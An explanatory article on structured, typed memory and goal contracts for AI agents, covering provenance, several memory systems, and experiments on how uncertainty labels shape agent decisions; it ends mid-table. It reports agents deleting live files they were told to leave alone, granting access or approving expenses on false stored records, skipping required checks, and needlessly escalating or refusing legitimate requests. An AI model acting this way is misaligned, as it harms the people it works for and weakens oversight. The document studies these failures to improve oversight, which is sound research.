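# Structured knowledge bases for AI agents: typed beliefs and machine-checkable goal contracts

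## What is a structured knowledge base for an AI agent, and what is it for?

A structured knowledge base for an AI agent stores individual statements outside the language model and labels each one. The labels show where the statement came from, which other statements it depends on, and whether the system treats it as an observation, someone's report, an assumption or a guess being tested. The memory products that developers commonly attach to agents simply store short sentences in ordinary English. Related designs treat goals in a similar way, adding conditions to the instruction that a program can check before, during and after the work. Supporters expect both mechanisms to make agents more reliable, and to help people see why an agent is about to do something and stop it if the reasons are bad.

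### The agent loop and the context window

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act through tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. The model names a tool to use, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

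Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write one turn of this loop as

a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q)

where a_t is the action at step t, o_t is what the agent can currently observe (including whatever part of its own history is still in view), m_t is what it has retrieved from memory, and Q is the task. The policy π is in practice the language model. Its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed while it works. So an event from last week that has dropped out of view, and that nobody wrote down, can affect today's action only if it left some trace in the files or servers the agent happens to look at.

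The context window is the text a model can refer to while it produces a response. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and counts the standing instructions, every message, every tool result, the tool descriptions, and the model's own output against its limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, and several of Anthropic's models take a million, but agents that work for hours on a large body of code can still run out of room.

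The usual remedy at that point is compaction, in which a model summarizes the conversation so far and the agent continues from the summary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) illustrates the danger with an example in which a user tells an agent on its first day never to call the production database directly. An important instruction that comes up only once tends to disappear by the third round of summarizing, and the agent then calls the database directly.

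Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, which is called context rot. It is disputed how much this contributes to problems on long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the context, and found that shortening the context made results worse. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a model with a million-token window stayed several points ahead of the same model with a 200,000-token window through twelve hours of work, although both could keep files and notes outside the window. Having external notes is therefore a poor reason to shrink the window. A better reason to keep them is that some information has to outlast any window, because sessions end and summaries omit details.

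### How a memory product works

The simplest external memory is a text file. The agent writes its progress there, and after a reset it reads the file and continues. Memory products such as Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* automate the note-taking.

At an interval the developer sets, such as the end of each session, a language model extracts statements worth keeping from the conversation. This step, called extraction, keeps only information that matches one of the developer's chosen topics, according to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*. In the next step, consolidation, the system compares the new statements with those it already has about the same user and adds, updates or removes entries. When the next request arrives, the agent retrieves either all the entries or those most similar to the request, and the developer's program inserts them into the prompt. Similarity search generally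 works by converting each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have similar lists.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pipeline in more detail. An extraction model receives the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation, and returns "candidate facts". For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar memories, and a language model picks one of four operations: add the candidate, use it to update an old entry, delete an old entry that it contradicts, or do nothing. A model thus decides, from its reading of a few sentences, both what counts as a fact and which older statements to change or delete.

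The word "fact" has a broad meaning in these products. Google's sample record consists of an identifier, the names of the agent and the user it belongs to, and a field called "fact" that contains one sentence. A measurement, a rumour and the agent's own conclusion would all go into that field in the same form.

Hu and colleagues distinguish token-level memory, which consists of discrete units such as pieces of text, from parametric memory in the model's weights and latent memory in its internal states. External stores have a clear advantage for anyone who wants to inspect or correct what an agent has stored. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, rate them strongest on provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and rate memory inside the model weakest.

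"Structured" can refer to the shape of stored content or to the labels attached to it, and the labels are what matter for typed beliefs. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) uses the word in the first sense. It divides stored memory into linear, vector and structured forms, where the structured form is either tiers of storage or a graph of entities and their relations. Du points out that a structured store can answer a request for all failures involving one service in the last seven days, which similarity search handles badly. But a graph edge reading "archive, copied to, new server" gives no more information about who checked the copy than the same statement in an English sentence.

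### The archive

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A company asks an agent to delete an archive from an old server once it has been safely copied to a new one. The job stretches over several sessions. When the agent picks it up again, its memory returns three sentences:

- copy succeeded
- nobody uses the archive
- safe to delete

Together they look like a finished case, and an agent that takes them at face value will delete the archive.

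"Copy succeeded" may come from the copying program's report that it finished without errors, from a colleague's message, or from a line in the agent's own plan about what would be done by evening. It could also refer only to a trial run on one folder. "Nobody uses the archive" might be the considered answer of the person responsible for it, a remark by someone who had never needed it, or an assumption the agent made so that it could continue the job. It may also have been true in March but stopped being true when the auditors arrived in April.

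"Safe to delete" differs from the other two sentences because very likely nobody observed or reported it. It is a conclusion, probably the agent's own, drawn from those two. The flat store gives all three the same standing, so a reader counts three pieces of evidence where there are at most two. If a later check shows that a folder is missing from the copy, the system may well correct the first sentence and leave the third unchanged, since no link connects them. Retrieval could add to the problem, because the request is to delete something if it is safe, and "safe to delete" is the closest match in wording. A similarity search would probably rank it high whether or not it is well founded.

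Current products keep some of this missing information. Google Cloud's service stores successive revisions of a memory and can delete entries after a set time. WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) reports that users of Google's assistant can now look up when it added or changed a piece of information about them. These dates show when an entry such as "nobody uses the archive" was written, but not the period for which it was true.

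*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what each memory should carry from the moment it is written: the type of source, the time, which agent wrote it, the supporting evidence, the kind of transformation that produced it (such as a summary or an inference), a confidence level and a history of updates. The survey also rates seven well-known memory systems on how they handle provenance. None had an explicit, documented mechanism for handling conflicts between memories, for spotting stale ones or for verifying them, although a few did part of this indirectly. The survey team did the ratings itself, without an independent second rater, but the pattern is consistent across the seven systems. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a design that links corrections to the memories they replace. A language model infers those links as it stores the text,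 with no confidence level or audit trail, so one wrong link silently corrupts the history.

Agents do sometimes delete files by mistake. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent followed them while clearing out the copy and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, the agent assumed that everything inside the test folder was a copy. It's hard to say whether a better memory would have helped, because a knowledge base can label only the beliefs that somebody has written into it.

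### The vocabulary of typed records and goals

Some recent designs aim to store the missing information alongside the content. For example, *MoM* (2026) argues that long-running agents need a memory they can query for what currently holds, along with its provenance and status. The parts of these designs are fairly consistent across papers, though their names vary.

A record's *epistemic status* is a label for how the system treats the statement in it. A *fact* is a record that the system treats as established, usually because a tool or measurement returned it, though it can still be wrong. A *reported claim* is a record that a source made a statement, which may or may not be true. An *assumption* is a statement the agent adopts without evidence so that it can keep working, and withdraws if it turns out to be wrong. A *hypothesis* is a possible answer that the agent is testing against evidence,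 and an *open question* is a question that has no answer yet.

*Provenance* is the recorded origin of a statement: its source, its time and how it entered the store. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* that recording source and time lets an agent distinguish between old evidence recovered from an archive and news that the world has changed.

A *justification* is the recorded link from a conclusion to the statements it rests on. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influenced it. A false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, and a log showing that the agent read the memory just before acting is not enough to tell whether the memory was evidence or only an influence. Justifications also make proper *retraction* possible. Retracting a statement means withdrawing it, together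 with whatever rests on it, from the set the agent may rely on, without erasing its history. The truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s were built around this operation.

The archive request also leaves the agent to decide what "safely copied" means, and labelling beliefs doesn't settle that. A *goal contract* states the goal with conditions that a program can check: *preconditions*, which must hold before an action or task starts, *postconditions*, which must hold when it is finished, and *invariants*, which must hold at every moment in between. The idea comes from software engineering, where Hoare logic and design by contract apply it to program code. A *verifier*, a program separate from the agent, decides whether each condition holds. For the archive, a contract might require every file on the old server to have an identical counterpart on the new one before any deletion begins.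 The verifier would compare the files and would not count the sentence "copy succeeded" as evidence, whatever its label.

*Oversight* means checking an agent and correcting it. The *overseer* may be a person or a monitoring system.

### Better performance and better oversight

Advocates of typed records and goal contracts make two claims, often together, that need different evidence: that the agent will do its tasks better, and that people will be better able to oversee it.

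Lin and colleagues give the performance promise an exact form. A memory is worth the loss it lets the agent avoid:

V(M) = R(∅) − R(M)

R(M) is the lowest expected loss that any permitted way of using memory M could achieve, and R(∅) is the same quantity for an empty memory. In their worked example, a plan depends on whether a piece of software is finished and whether an audit is still valid. Each is true with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and a joint release may go ahead only if both are true. A wrong answer adds 1/4 to the loss for the software, 1/4 for the audit and 1/2 for the release. With an empty memory, the best possible guesses give an expected loss of 3/8. A memory that holds only the state of the software reduces this to 1/4, so its value is 1/8.

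That is the memory's value to an ideal reader. Another agent might fall back on a default plan, in which nothing is ready, whenever either answer is missing. It would still lose 3/8, so the same memory would be worth nothing to it. Likewise, labeling "nobody uses the archive" as an assumption improves the agent's performance only if the model acts differently when it reads the label, such as by asking around before it deletes the archive.

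The promise of better oversight starts from what Wang and colleagues call an accountability gap. A correct final result does not reveal which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified, or how memory shaped the decisions. Suppose the agent with the three flat sentences deletes the archive and the copy happens to be complete. The task has succeeded, but the overseer has learned nothing about whether the next deletion will be safe. Labels might leave the success rate unchanged and still let an overseer notice, before the deletion, that the case for deleting depends entirely on one untested assumption.

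Most published work so far has focused on performance. Chhikara and colleagues, for example, present their system in terms of answer quality, speed and token use. Du lists usefulness and governance (privacy, deletion and compliance with an organization's policies) as separate design aims that can conflict. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, quotes a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored state than to "governing, recovering, or relinquishing it".

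To test whether the labels or the contract improve performance, researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without them and compare success and cost. To test whether they improve oversight, researchers can measure how many bad actions a person or a monitor catches using the records, how many good ones they block by mistake, and how long they take. Good results on the first test don't imply good results on the second. An agent that labels its own guesses as facts may complete most of its tasks and still leave its overseer worse informed than three plain sentences would, because the labels make the guesses look more reliable than they are.

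## What status can a record carry, and who assigns it?

A label such as "fact" or "reported claim" can cover a statement's origin, the agent's attitude toward it, and its timing. The agent may have learned the statement by observation, been told it, or inferred it from other statements. The agent may treat it as a fact, an assumption, a hypothesis, an open question or an opinion (a judgement that no measurement would settle). Timing includes both when the statement is true and when it entered the store, which can be months apart.

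A record's source and the agent's attitude toward it vary independently. An agent can accept a colleague's remark as fact or set it aside for checking, and the colleague is the source either way. "Assumption" describes an attitude, while "reported claim" describes only a source. A system with a single field for both can record only one of them.

The standards body MPAI has specified a data type called "Knowledge" with separate fields for whether a proposition is true, whether a given person or program believes it, and what kind of evidence supports it, such as perception, testimony or inference. Other fields hold the time of observation, the period of validity and the identifier of any older record it replaces. The field for epistemic status can be known, believed, false-belief, uncertain or unknown. The value "false-belief" combines what somebody thinks with whether it is true, even though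 these have separate fields. That works for modelling another person's mistake, but an agent can't sensibly apply it to something it currently believes. The field also has no value for an assumption or a hypothesis.

Database designers call a store bi-temporal when it tracks when a fact was valid separately from when the system recorded it. *HINDSIGHT IS 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) cites the memory product Zep as an example. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) reports that Zep stores when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. The system can therefore work out where a user lived in February even after the user has moved.

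Keeping both times also distinguishes two similar-looking corrections. If the archive was unused until the auditors arrived in April, the March record is still correct about March and needs an end date. If somebody was using it all along, the record needs to be retracted. The recording date matters most to an overseer who wants to know what information the agent had when it acted.

### The archive as typed records

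Suppose a colleague wrote on 12 March that nobody used the archive, the copying program finished without errors on 2 April, and the agent concluded everything else in the three sentences about the archive. With types, those sentences become six records.

| Record | Origin | Status | Period it concerns | Recorded | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The copying program finished without errors | observed | fact | 2 April | 2 April | – |
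| 2. The new server has a complete copy | inferred | hypothesis | from 2 April | 2 April | 1 |
| 3. Did the run cover every folder? | – | open question | 2 April | 2 April | – |
| 4. A colleague wrote that nobody uses the archive | told | reported claim | 12 March | 12 March | – |
| 5. Nobody has started using it since | none | assumption | since 12 March | 2 April | – |
| 6. The archive is safe to delete | inferred | hypothesis | from 2 April | 2 April | 2, 4, 5 |

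"Copy succeeded" is now split into the message the program returned and the agent's interpretation of that message. Record 1, the message, remains a fact even if half the files are missing. Record 5 wasn't in the flat store and appears only because the colleague's message now has a date. Record 6 can't currently be a fact because it depends on an assumption and an untested hypothesis.

### Which changes of status make sense

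Origin and recording date describe past events, so later events should not change them. If the agent compares the files and finds them identical, it should write a new observed record and link it to record 2, leaving the program's message unchanged.

A record's status has to be able to change. An open question can acquire candidate answers, each of which is a hypothesis. A hypothesis can become a fact if it passes a test, and is dropped if it fails. An assumption can become a fact once somebody checks it, and the agent must be free to withdraw it at any time. A fact must also be able to lose its status, since tools sometimes return wrong results.

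A knowledge base should not allow a statement to rise in status merely because the agent keeps encountering it. For example, an agent might write down an assumption, read it back the next day and repeat it in a summary, from which the extraction step then creates a second record. The two records would appear to confirm each other, though neither has any evidence behind it. The knowledge base should also prevent a conclusion from having a firmer status than its premises can support, unless the conclusion has evidence of its own.

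Three recent designs show how far working systems follow these rules.

### Four networks

Hindsight, released in December 2025, sorts an agent's memories into four "networks". The world network holds statements about the outside world, such as where Alice works. The experience network holds what the agent itself did, such as recommending a national park to Alice. The opinion network holds the agent's judgements, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The observation network holds short summaries of a person or thing. A language model writes these "observations" from the other records, so they are inferences despite their name.

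Each memory is a tuple:

f = (u, b, t, v, τ_s, τ_e, τ_m, ℓ, c, x)

u identifies the memory, and b identifies the bank it belongs to. t is the text, and v is its embedding. The event it describes ran from τ_s to τ_e, and somebody mentioned it at τ_m. The type ℓ is one of the four networks, c is the confidence (for opinions only), and x holds other details, such as how often the agent has used the memory.

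Three operations work on the bank B:

- Retain(B, D) → M′ takes in new material D, such as a conversation, and returns the updated networks M′. A language model extracts two to five self-contained passages per conversation, each with its dates, the people involved and a type. The system then links memories that share an entity, lie close in time, resemble each other or describe cause and effect.
- Recall(B, Q, k) → {f_1, …, f_n} finds memories for a query Q that fit into k tokens. It searches by meaning, by keyword, along the links and by date, merges the four ranked lists, and has a second model reorder the best candidates.
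- Reflect(B, Q, Θ) → (r, O′) writes a response r and may add to the opinions, giving O′. The profile Θ sets how skeptical, literal and empathetic the agent should be.

Latimer and colleagues describe the contents of the world network as objective facts. But in a system that learns from conversations, most of them are things somebody said, and the tuple has no field to separate hearsay from measurement and no type for assumptions. An opinion carries a short written rationale and a list of the entities it mentions, but no links to the records it rests on. The causal links in the memory graph connect events with their effects, not conclusions with their evidence.

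LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories, here about 115,000 tokens spread over some 50 sessions. In the reported results, the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 39.0% correctly with the entire history in its context window and 83.6% with Hindsight. On questions that draw on several sessions, its score rose from 21.1% to 79.7%. Hindsight's overall score was 89.0% with a 120-billion-parameter model and 91.4% with Gemini 3 Pro writing the final answers. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, Hindsight scored 83.2% with the 20B model, against 75.8% for the earlier open system Memobase. Three of the seven authors work at Vectorize.io, the company that publishes the code. The most reliable comparison is between the 20B model with and without Hindsight, because the competitors' scores come from other companies' reports.

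But that comparison changes the extraction, the dates, the four searches and the reordering as well as the typing. Latimer and colleagues don't report results for a version with the same retrieval and a single undivided network. They also ran the tests with a neutral profile and little room for opinions, because the benchmark questions are about facts. The gain of 44.6 points is therefore evidence for the whole system, but only weak evidence about the four types.

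An outside comparison suggests that retrieval matters more than types. Sheverev and colleagues had several systems answer 66 questions about 81 scientific papers, allowing each about 30,000 characters of retrieved text per question. Hindsight scored 6.53 out of 10. Simple retrieval, which fetches the most similar passages, scored 7.25, and the team's own system scored 7.19. Their AI judge can't reliably distinguish scores less than about one point apart, so Hindsight may not be worse, but its types brought no visible advantage on this material. On a second collection of papers, the largest improvement they measured came from adding keyword search to embedding search. Hindsight already has keyword search, which may explain part of its gain on conversations.

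### Facts that stay facts

SLEUTH, from July 2026, gives better evidence on typing because its author tested versions with fewer types and the same search tools. *TRACK, RANK, CRACK* (Liu, 2026) applies SLEUTH to questions that need a chain of lookups, such as who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the state that the performer of *Mingus Plays Piano* comes from. This is a "4-hop" question because the agent has to find the performer, the state, the city and the winner in order. The agent has twenty turns and a small collection of paragraphs to search.

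After every tool call the agent writes out its complete working memory:

W_t = (F_t, H_t, Q_t)

F_t is a list of confirmed facts, each with the title of its source. H_t holds candidate answers ranked by evidence, each with a confidence of high, medium or low and the numbers of the facts for and against it. Q_t holds open questions, each with a proposed search and a priority. The agent adds new facts, re-ranks the candidate answers, removes questions it has answered and runs the search proposed for the highest-priority question that remains. It does this through prompting alone, with no extra training.

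Making uncertainty explicit led the agent to keep checking answers it already had, and it ran out of turns on 24.7% of the 4-hop questions. In 92% of those cases, the correct answer was already in its history. Liu therefore added a reminder at turn 14 for the agent to answer from what it has, provided it has at least two facts. The reminder raised accuracy on 4-hop questions from 49.1% to 53.1%, but made almost no difference to ReAct, a standard agent that reasons and searches without a structured memory.

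The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions are grouped by number of hops. All versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Version | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no working memory | 54.6 | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Free-form notes | 54.5 | 53.0 | 41.7 |
| Facts only | 61.6 | 60.5 | 49.9 |
| Facts and open questions | 61.3 | 59.1 | 47.7 |
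| Facts and hypotheses | 61.3 | 60.1 | 48.9 |
| Full SLEUTH | 66.5 | 63.7 | 53.1 |

The largest gain, seven or eight points, comes from replacing free-form notes with a list of sourced facts. That list has only one type of record, so the gain can't come from distinguishing between statuses. Adding hypotheses or open questions alone to the facts made results slightly worse, but adding both improved them by three to five points. Liu's explanation is that open questions are useful only when there are rival hypotheses to decide between.

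This is a single study, and the last 3.2 points amount to only 13 of the 405 4-hop questions. But the full version also scored highest on the two other benchmarks, HotpotQA (66.1% against 62.6% for the next best version) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (76.4% against 75.0%). The comparison with free-form notes is harder to interpret, because Liu doesn't make clear whether that version received the reminder at turn 14.

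SLEUTH never retracts a fact within an episode (F_t ⊇ F_{t−1}). Liu defends this by arguing that agents lose correct facts far more often than they record wrong ones. In 96% of the cases where the agent answered a 4-hop question wrongly, it had found at least three quarters of the relevant paragraphs.

A true fact can still mislead an agent. One question depended on identifying the city where a certain man went to work during the California gold rush. The agent correctly confirmed that Samuel Brannan worked in San Francisco at that time, then looked for San Francisco's neighbors. The question meant Sacramento, which Brannan founded. "Brannan worked in San Francisco" was labeled correctly, but the agent also assumed that San Francisco was the city in the question. This was only a hypothesis, and the agent never checked Sacramento.

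The rule seems reasonable for twenty turns over a fixed set of paragraphs that don't contradict each other. It would be a poor one for the archive job, because that job runs for weeks while people start and stop using the files.

### Hypotheses that become facts

When an agent works with the same person for months, its old facts go out of date. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory for such agents that labels each record as a fact or a hypothesis and gives it a numerical weight. A hypothesis becomes a fact when repeated support raises its weight to 0.80, but a fact never becomes a hypothesis again.

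For each message from the user, the system retrieves the ten most relevant beliefs and computes how surprising the message is:

x = ρ (½ d_sem + ½ d_con)

The term d_sem measures how much the message differs in meaning from the retrieved beliefs. A small model trained to detect contradictions estimates the probability that the message contradicts each belief, and d_con is the highest of these probabilities. The factor ρ is high when a few beliefs dominate the search results and low when the scores are spread evenly, so a vague match counts for less.

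If x is at most 0.2, the message strengthens the beliefs it supports. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the system writes a new hypothesis with a weight between 0.50 and 0.70. Above 0.6, the system stores the message directly as a fact with a weight of 0.85 and lowers the weights of the beliefs it contradicts. When a coffee drinker starts ordering tea, the first order or two should produce a hypothesis, and further orders should turn it into a fact.

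A message in the top band, which clashes sharply with the system's stored beliefs, skips the hypothesis stage even though it could equally be a joke or a misunderstanding. Zhong and colleagues found such mistakes to be rare in practice, with five unwarranted corrections out of 612 on a benchmark that another group had built.

Promotion was less accurate. On LoCoMo the system created an average of 123 hypotheses per conversation and promoted 43, with a precision of 0.78, which presumably means that about nine of the 43 should not have become facts. These records remain facts permanently. If later messages contradict one, its weight falls towards zero and searches seldom return it, but its type stays the same. The system keeps such records because old habits sometimes return, and the history is then useful. A separate status for retracted facts would preserve the history just as well, and people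 reading the store wouldn't have to know that a weight of 0.05 means the system no longer accepts the "fact".

With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, PreCoMem scored 85.1% on LoCoMo, one point above the best competitor, and 89.4% on LongMemEval, three points above. Zhong and colleagues also built their own test, DiMoBench, in which five invented users reverse their attitudes partway through a 350-turn conversation without saying so. After the change, PreCoMem settled at 84% and its three strongest competitors between 78% and 80%.

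They also removed the hypothesis stage while leaving retrieval unchanged. When the middle band of messages was treated like the top band, accuracy with a smaller model fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on LoCoMo and from 84.3% to 81.2% on LongMemEval. This variant also weakened older beliefs more often, so the label isn't the only difference. A test on the other group's benchmark, AMemGym, came closer to isolating the label. There, the system stored middle-band messages as settled beliefs, and accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 44.4%.

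The hypothesis stage thus seems to help by one to four points. Any benefit has to come from which beliefs the system keeps and retrieves, not from more careful reading, because the model that answers the user sees only the text of each belief, without its type or weight.

### Who assigns the label

In all three designs a language model does much of the labelling. Hindsight's extraction model chooses a type in the same pass that rewrites the conversation, and the rewrite can lose the speaker's "I think". In SLEUTH the agent labels its own findings. A program can check that the three headings are present, but nothing checks that a "confirmed" fact appears in the cited source. PreCoMem leaves less to the model. Fixed thresholds decide whether a message becomes a hypothesis or a fact, and the model supplies the wording and a starting weight within narrow limits. When Zhong and colleagues let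 the model make the entire decision, accuracy fell by about three points on both main benchmarks, and around 8% of the model's decisions lacked a target, contradicted themselves or weren't valid data.

Models don't always maintain the labels, either. Given the same prompt as Claude, GLM-5 kept SLEUTH's three lists on only about 15% of turns. A stricter prompt, together with a program that rejected incomplete responses, raised this to 99%, and accuracy on 4-hop questions rose from 29.9% to 48.9%.

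Neither Latimer and colleagues nor Liu reports how often the labels are right. Fact and judgement are hard to separate, even for the people who write the instructions. Hindsight's prompt for entity summaries forbids opinions but gives "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as an example of a good factual statement.

It is worse for a model to label a guess as a fact than to label a fact as a hypothesis. If a fact is labelled as a hypothesis, the agent may waste time checking it, or PreCoMem may eventually delete it for lack of support. But labelling a guess as a fact switches off the mechanisms that would have caught the mistake. SLEUTH keeps the guess until the end of the episode, and PreCoMem never deletes it by default. In Hindsight, only opinions carry a confidence that later evidence can lower, so a judgement misfiled in the world network doesn't get that review and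 can also feed into the summaries of everyone it mentions.

The software that runs the tools can supply some of the labels instead of the model. It already tracks which tool returned a result, which user sent a message and when each arrived, so it can fill in the origin and the recording date. It can also block a hypothesis from being relabeled as a fact until a named check has passed. The model would still have to determine which period a statement concerns and whether it is an opinion.

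Assigning a record's origin takes some care. When a search tool returns a web page, the agent has observed that the page contains a sentence, but what the sentence says is still only a reported claim.

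## Does an agent act differently on a record marked as uncertain?

Suppose the knowledge base holds the colleague's remark about the archive as a reported claim. That label can affect the deletion only if it is still there when the agent retrieves the record and the model acts on the label. Experiments from 2026 show that both conditions often fail, although recent models do much better with some kinds of label than with others.

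### Confident wording and named sources

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave agents the same false record in seven wordings. Each agent controlled access to resources and could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if the person's clearance was unclear. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, were viewer, editor, admin, and owner. Alice, a fictional employee, was a viewer, but the agent's memory listed her as an admin. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

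| Wording of the false record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, falsely credited to an official record | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
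| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests. When the record was worded as a plain fact, the agents granted everything an admin may have and refused only owner-level requests. Naming a user as the source made only Haiku noticeably more careful, while tentative wording sharply cut wrongful grants on every model. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a record sounds rather than where it came from.

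A general tendency to grant requests could also explain the top rows, so Kwon reversed the error. This time Alice was an admin but the memory listed her as a viewer, and all three models tested refused legitimate requests every time. In a second task, an agent approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. With every model, it wrongly approved 38% of them, whether the record stated the figure as plain fact or attributed it to a user or an official record. Hedges were less effective than in the first task. With "probably", Sonnet still wrongly approved 33%, and only a note that nobody had ever reconciled the figure brought all five models to 5% or less.

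Some hedges have little effect on what an agent does. On four of the five models, "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many wrongful grants as the flat statement. In 18 of 19 such grants by Sonnet, its written reasoning mentioned that the evidence was weak, but the model still granted access. The reasoning from GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned this.

Kwon worked alone, and each cell of the table covers only 72 decisions in constructed scenarios. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable, so the percentages describe these scenarios and are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. A rerun of the wordings on three models at temperature 0.7 showed the same broad pattern. None of the five models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and the effect may be weaker in better ones. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, wrongly granted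 5% of requests based on hearsay, compared with 27% to 54% for the original five, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini granted 41%.

### What happens to a hedge in storage

Memory products rewrite what people say before an agent sees it. Kwon passed five casual remarks about Alice's promotion through Mem0 and through LangMem, a memory library from LangChain. Both products turned all five into unqualified statements. A control store kept every message verbatim.

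This result is weaker than it sounds. All five remarks assert the promotion outright, in a casual tone, although Kwon describes them as hedged. The products mostly removed the speaker's name, and the score counted a record as rewritten if it no longer named a speaker. The verbatim store puts the speaker's name in front of every message, so it was bound to score zero.

Kwon's smaller test of Zep used real hedges about twelve people. "Probably an admin" never became a flat fact, but "rumor has it" did in eleven of twelve cases, and claims credited to somebody lost their source in all twelve. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) also presents a program that compares each new memory with its source text and looks for missing hedges, speakers and dates. It flagged five of eight memories that an unmodified Mem0 wrote from hedged hearsay. About a quarter of its flags on real output are false alarms, and its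 word lists catch only about half of all attributions. Losing such details accounted for 55% of the bad memories written from conversational hearsay but 7% of those written from business email.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by another group, found the same problem at a lower rate on newer models. The team wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version, the user states a claim, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the claim comes only from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. The team tested seven memory-writing prompts, most of them adapted from existing products, on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some unapproved claims as if the user had made or approved them. This happened to 17.8% of the unapproved claims on average. The models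 left out another 74%, so they misrepresented about two thirds of the claims they did store. An instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced the rate to 9.9%, even though the models now had to keep the claims.

Notes can also lose the conditions under which a statement applies. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during routine chores. One agent then noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than the instruction behind them. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, agents with these notes skipped a necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.7. Without any memory, both models did so in less than 1% of cases. Raw transcripts of the same chores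 usually did less harm than the notes, but about as much on tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions. Verbatim storage therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also overgeneralize an instruction when reading it.

The format of the label also affects whether the uncertainty survives when a model shortens a record. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with labelled lines for source and certainty and one with the same information in brackets. A model then compressed eight notes into either 25 or 12 words. The uncertainty survived in 30.3% of the labelled records and 14.4% of the bracketed ones on Haiku 4.5, and in 56.1% and 40.8% on Sonnet 4.5. A repeat on Haiku with 60 new claims and a preregistered prediction gave a difference of 15.6 points. Full sentences about the source and certainty did roughly as well as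 labels, but a program can check for a labelled line much more easily than it can interpret a sentence. The labelled form did worst when sources disagreed, because it had room for only one source. The archive would have this problem as soon as the auditors contradicted the colleague.

Even the better format lost the uncertainty in at least about half the cases. A safer design keeps the uncertainty label in a separate database field that the summarizing model never rewrites.

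### Tags, warnings and permissions

Even when a record keeps its uncertainty label, the agent may not act differently. In another version of the access test, Kwon left the false clearance as a flat statement and added a note that it was unverified. Wrongful grants fell from 77% to 18% on Sonnet and to 33% on Haiku. They barely changed on Llama (71%) and did not change on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the record was correct, the note led Haiku to escalate 74% of requests needlessly and Sonnet 42%. Qwen, which had ignored the note, escalated none.

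Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore a tag next to a confident statement more easily than doubt expressed in the statement itself. This doesn't fit all the data, because "recorded but never verified" is also a note attached to a confident statement, and it reduced wrongful grants to about zero on all five models. Small differences in phrasing seem to matter in ways nobody has explained.

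A stronger instruction told the agents that the record was unreliable and that they must escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrongful grants stopped on every model, but every model also escalated every request when the record was correct. A change at the storage stage was more selective. When Kwon told the extraction model to keep the speaker's hedges, wrongful grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements people had made confidently.

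Zhan and colleagues got much better results from labels. They gave seven models a stored claim and a later task that depended on it. The user had authorized that use of the claim in half the cases, and nobody had in the rest. A model that respects the difference should act only when the use was authorized.

| What the model saw | Unauthorized actions (%) | Authorized tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
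| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
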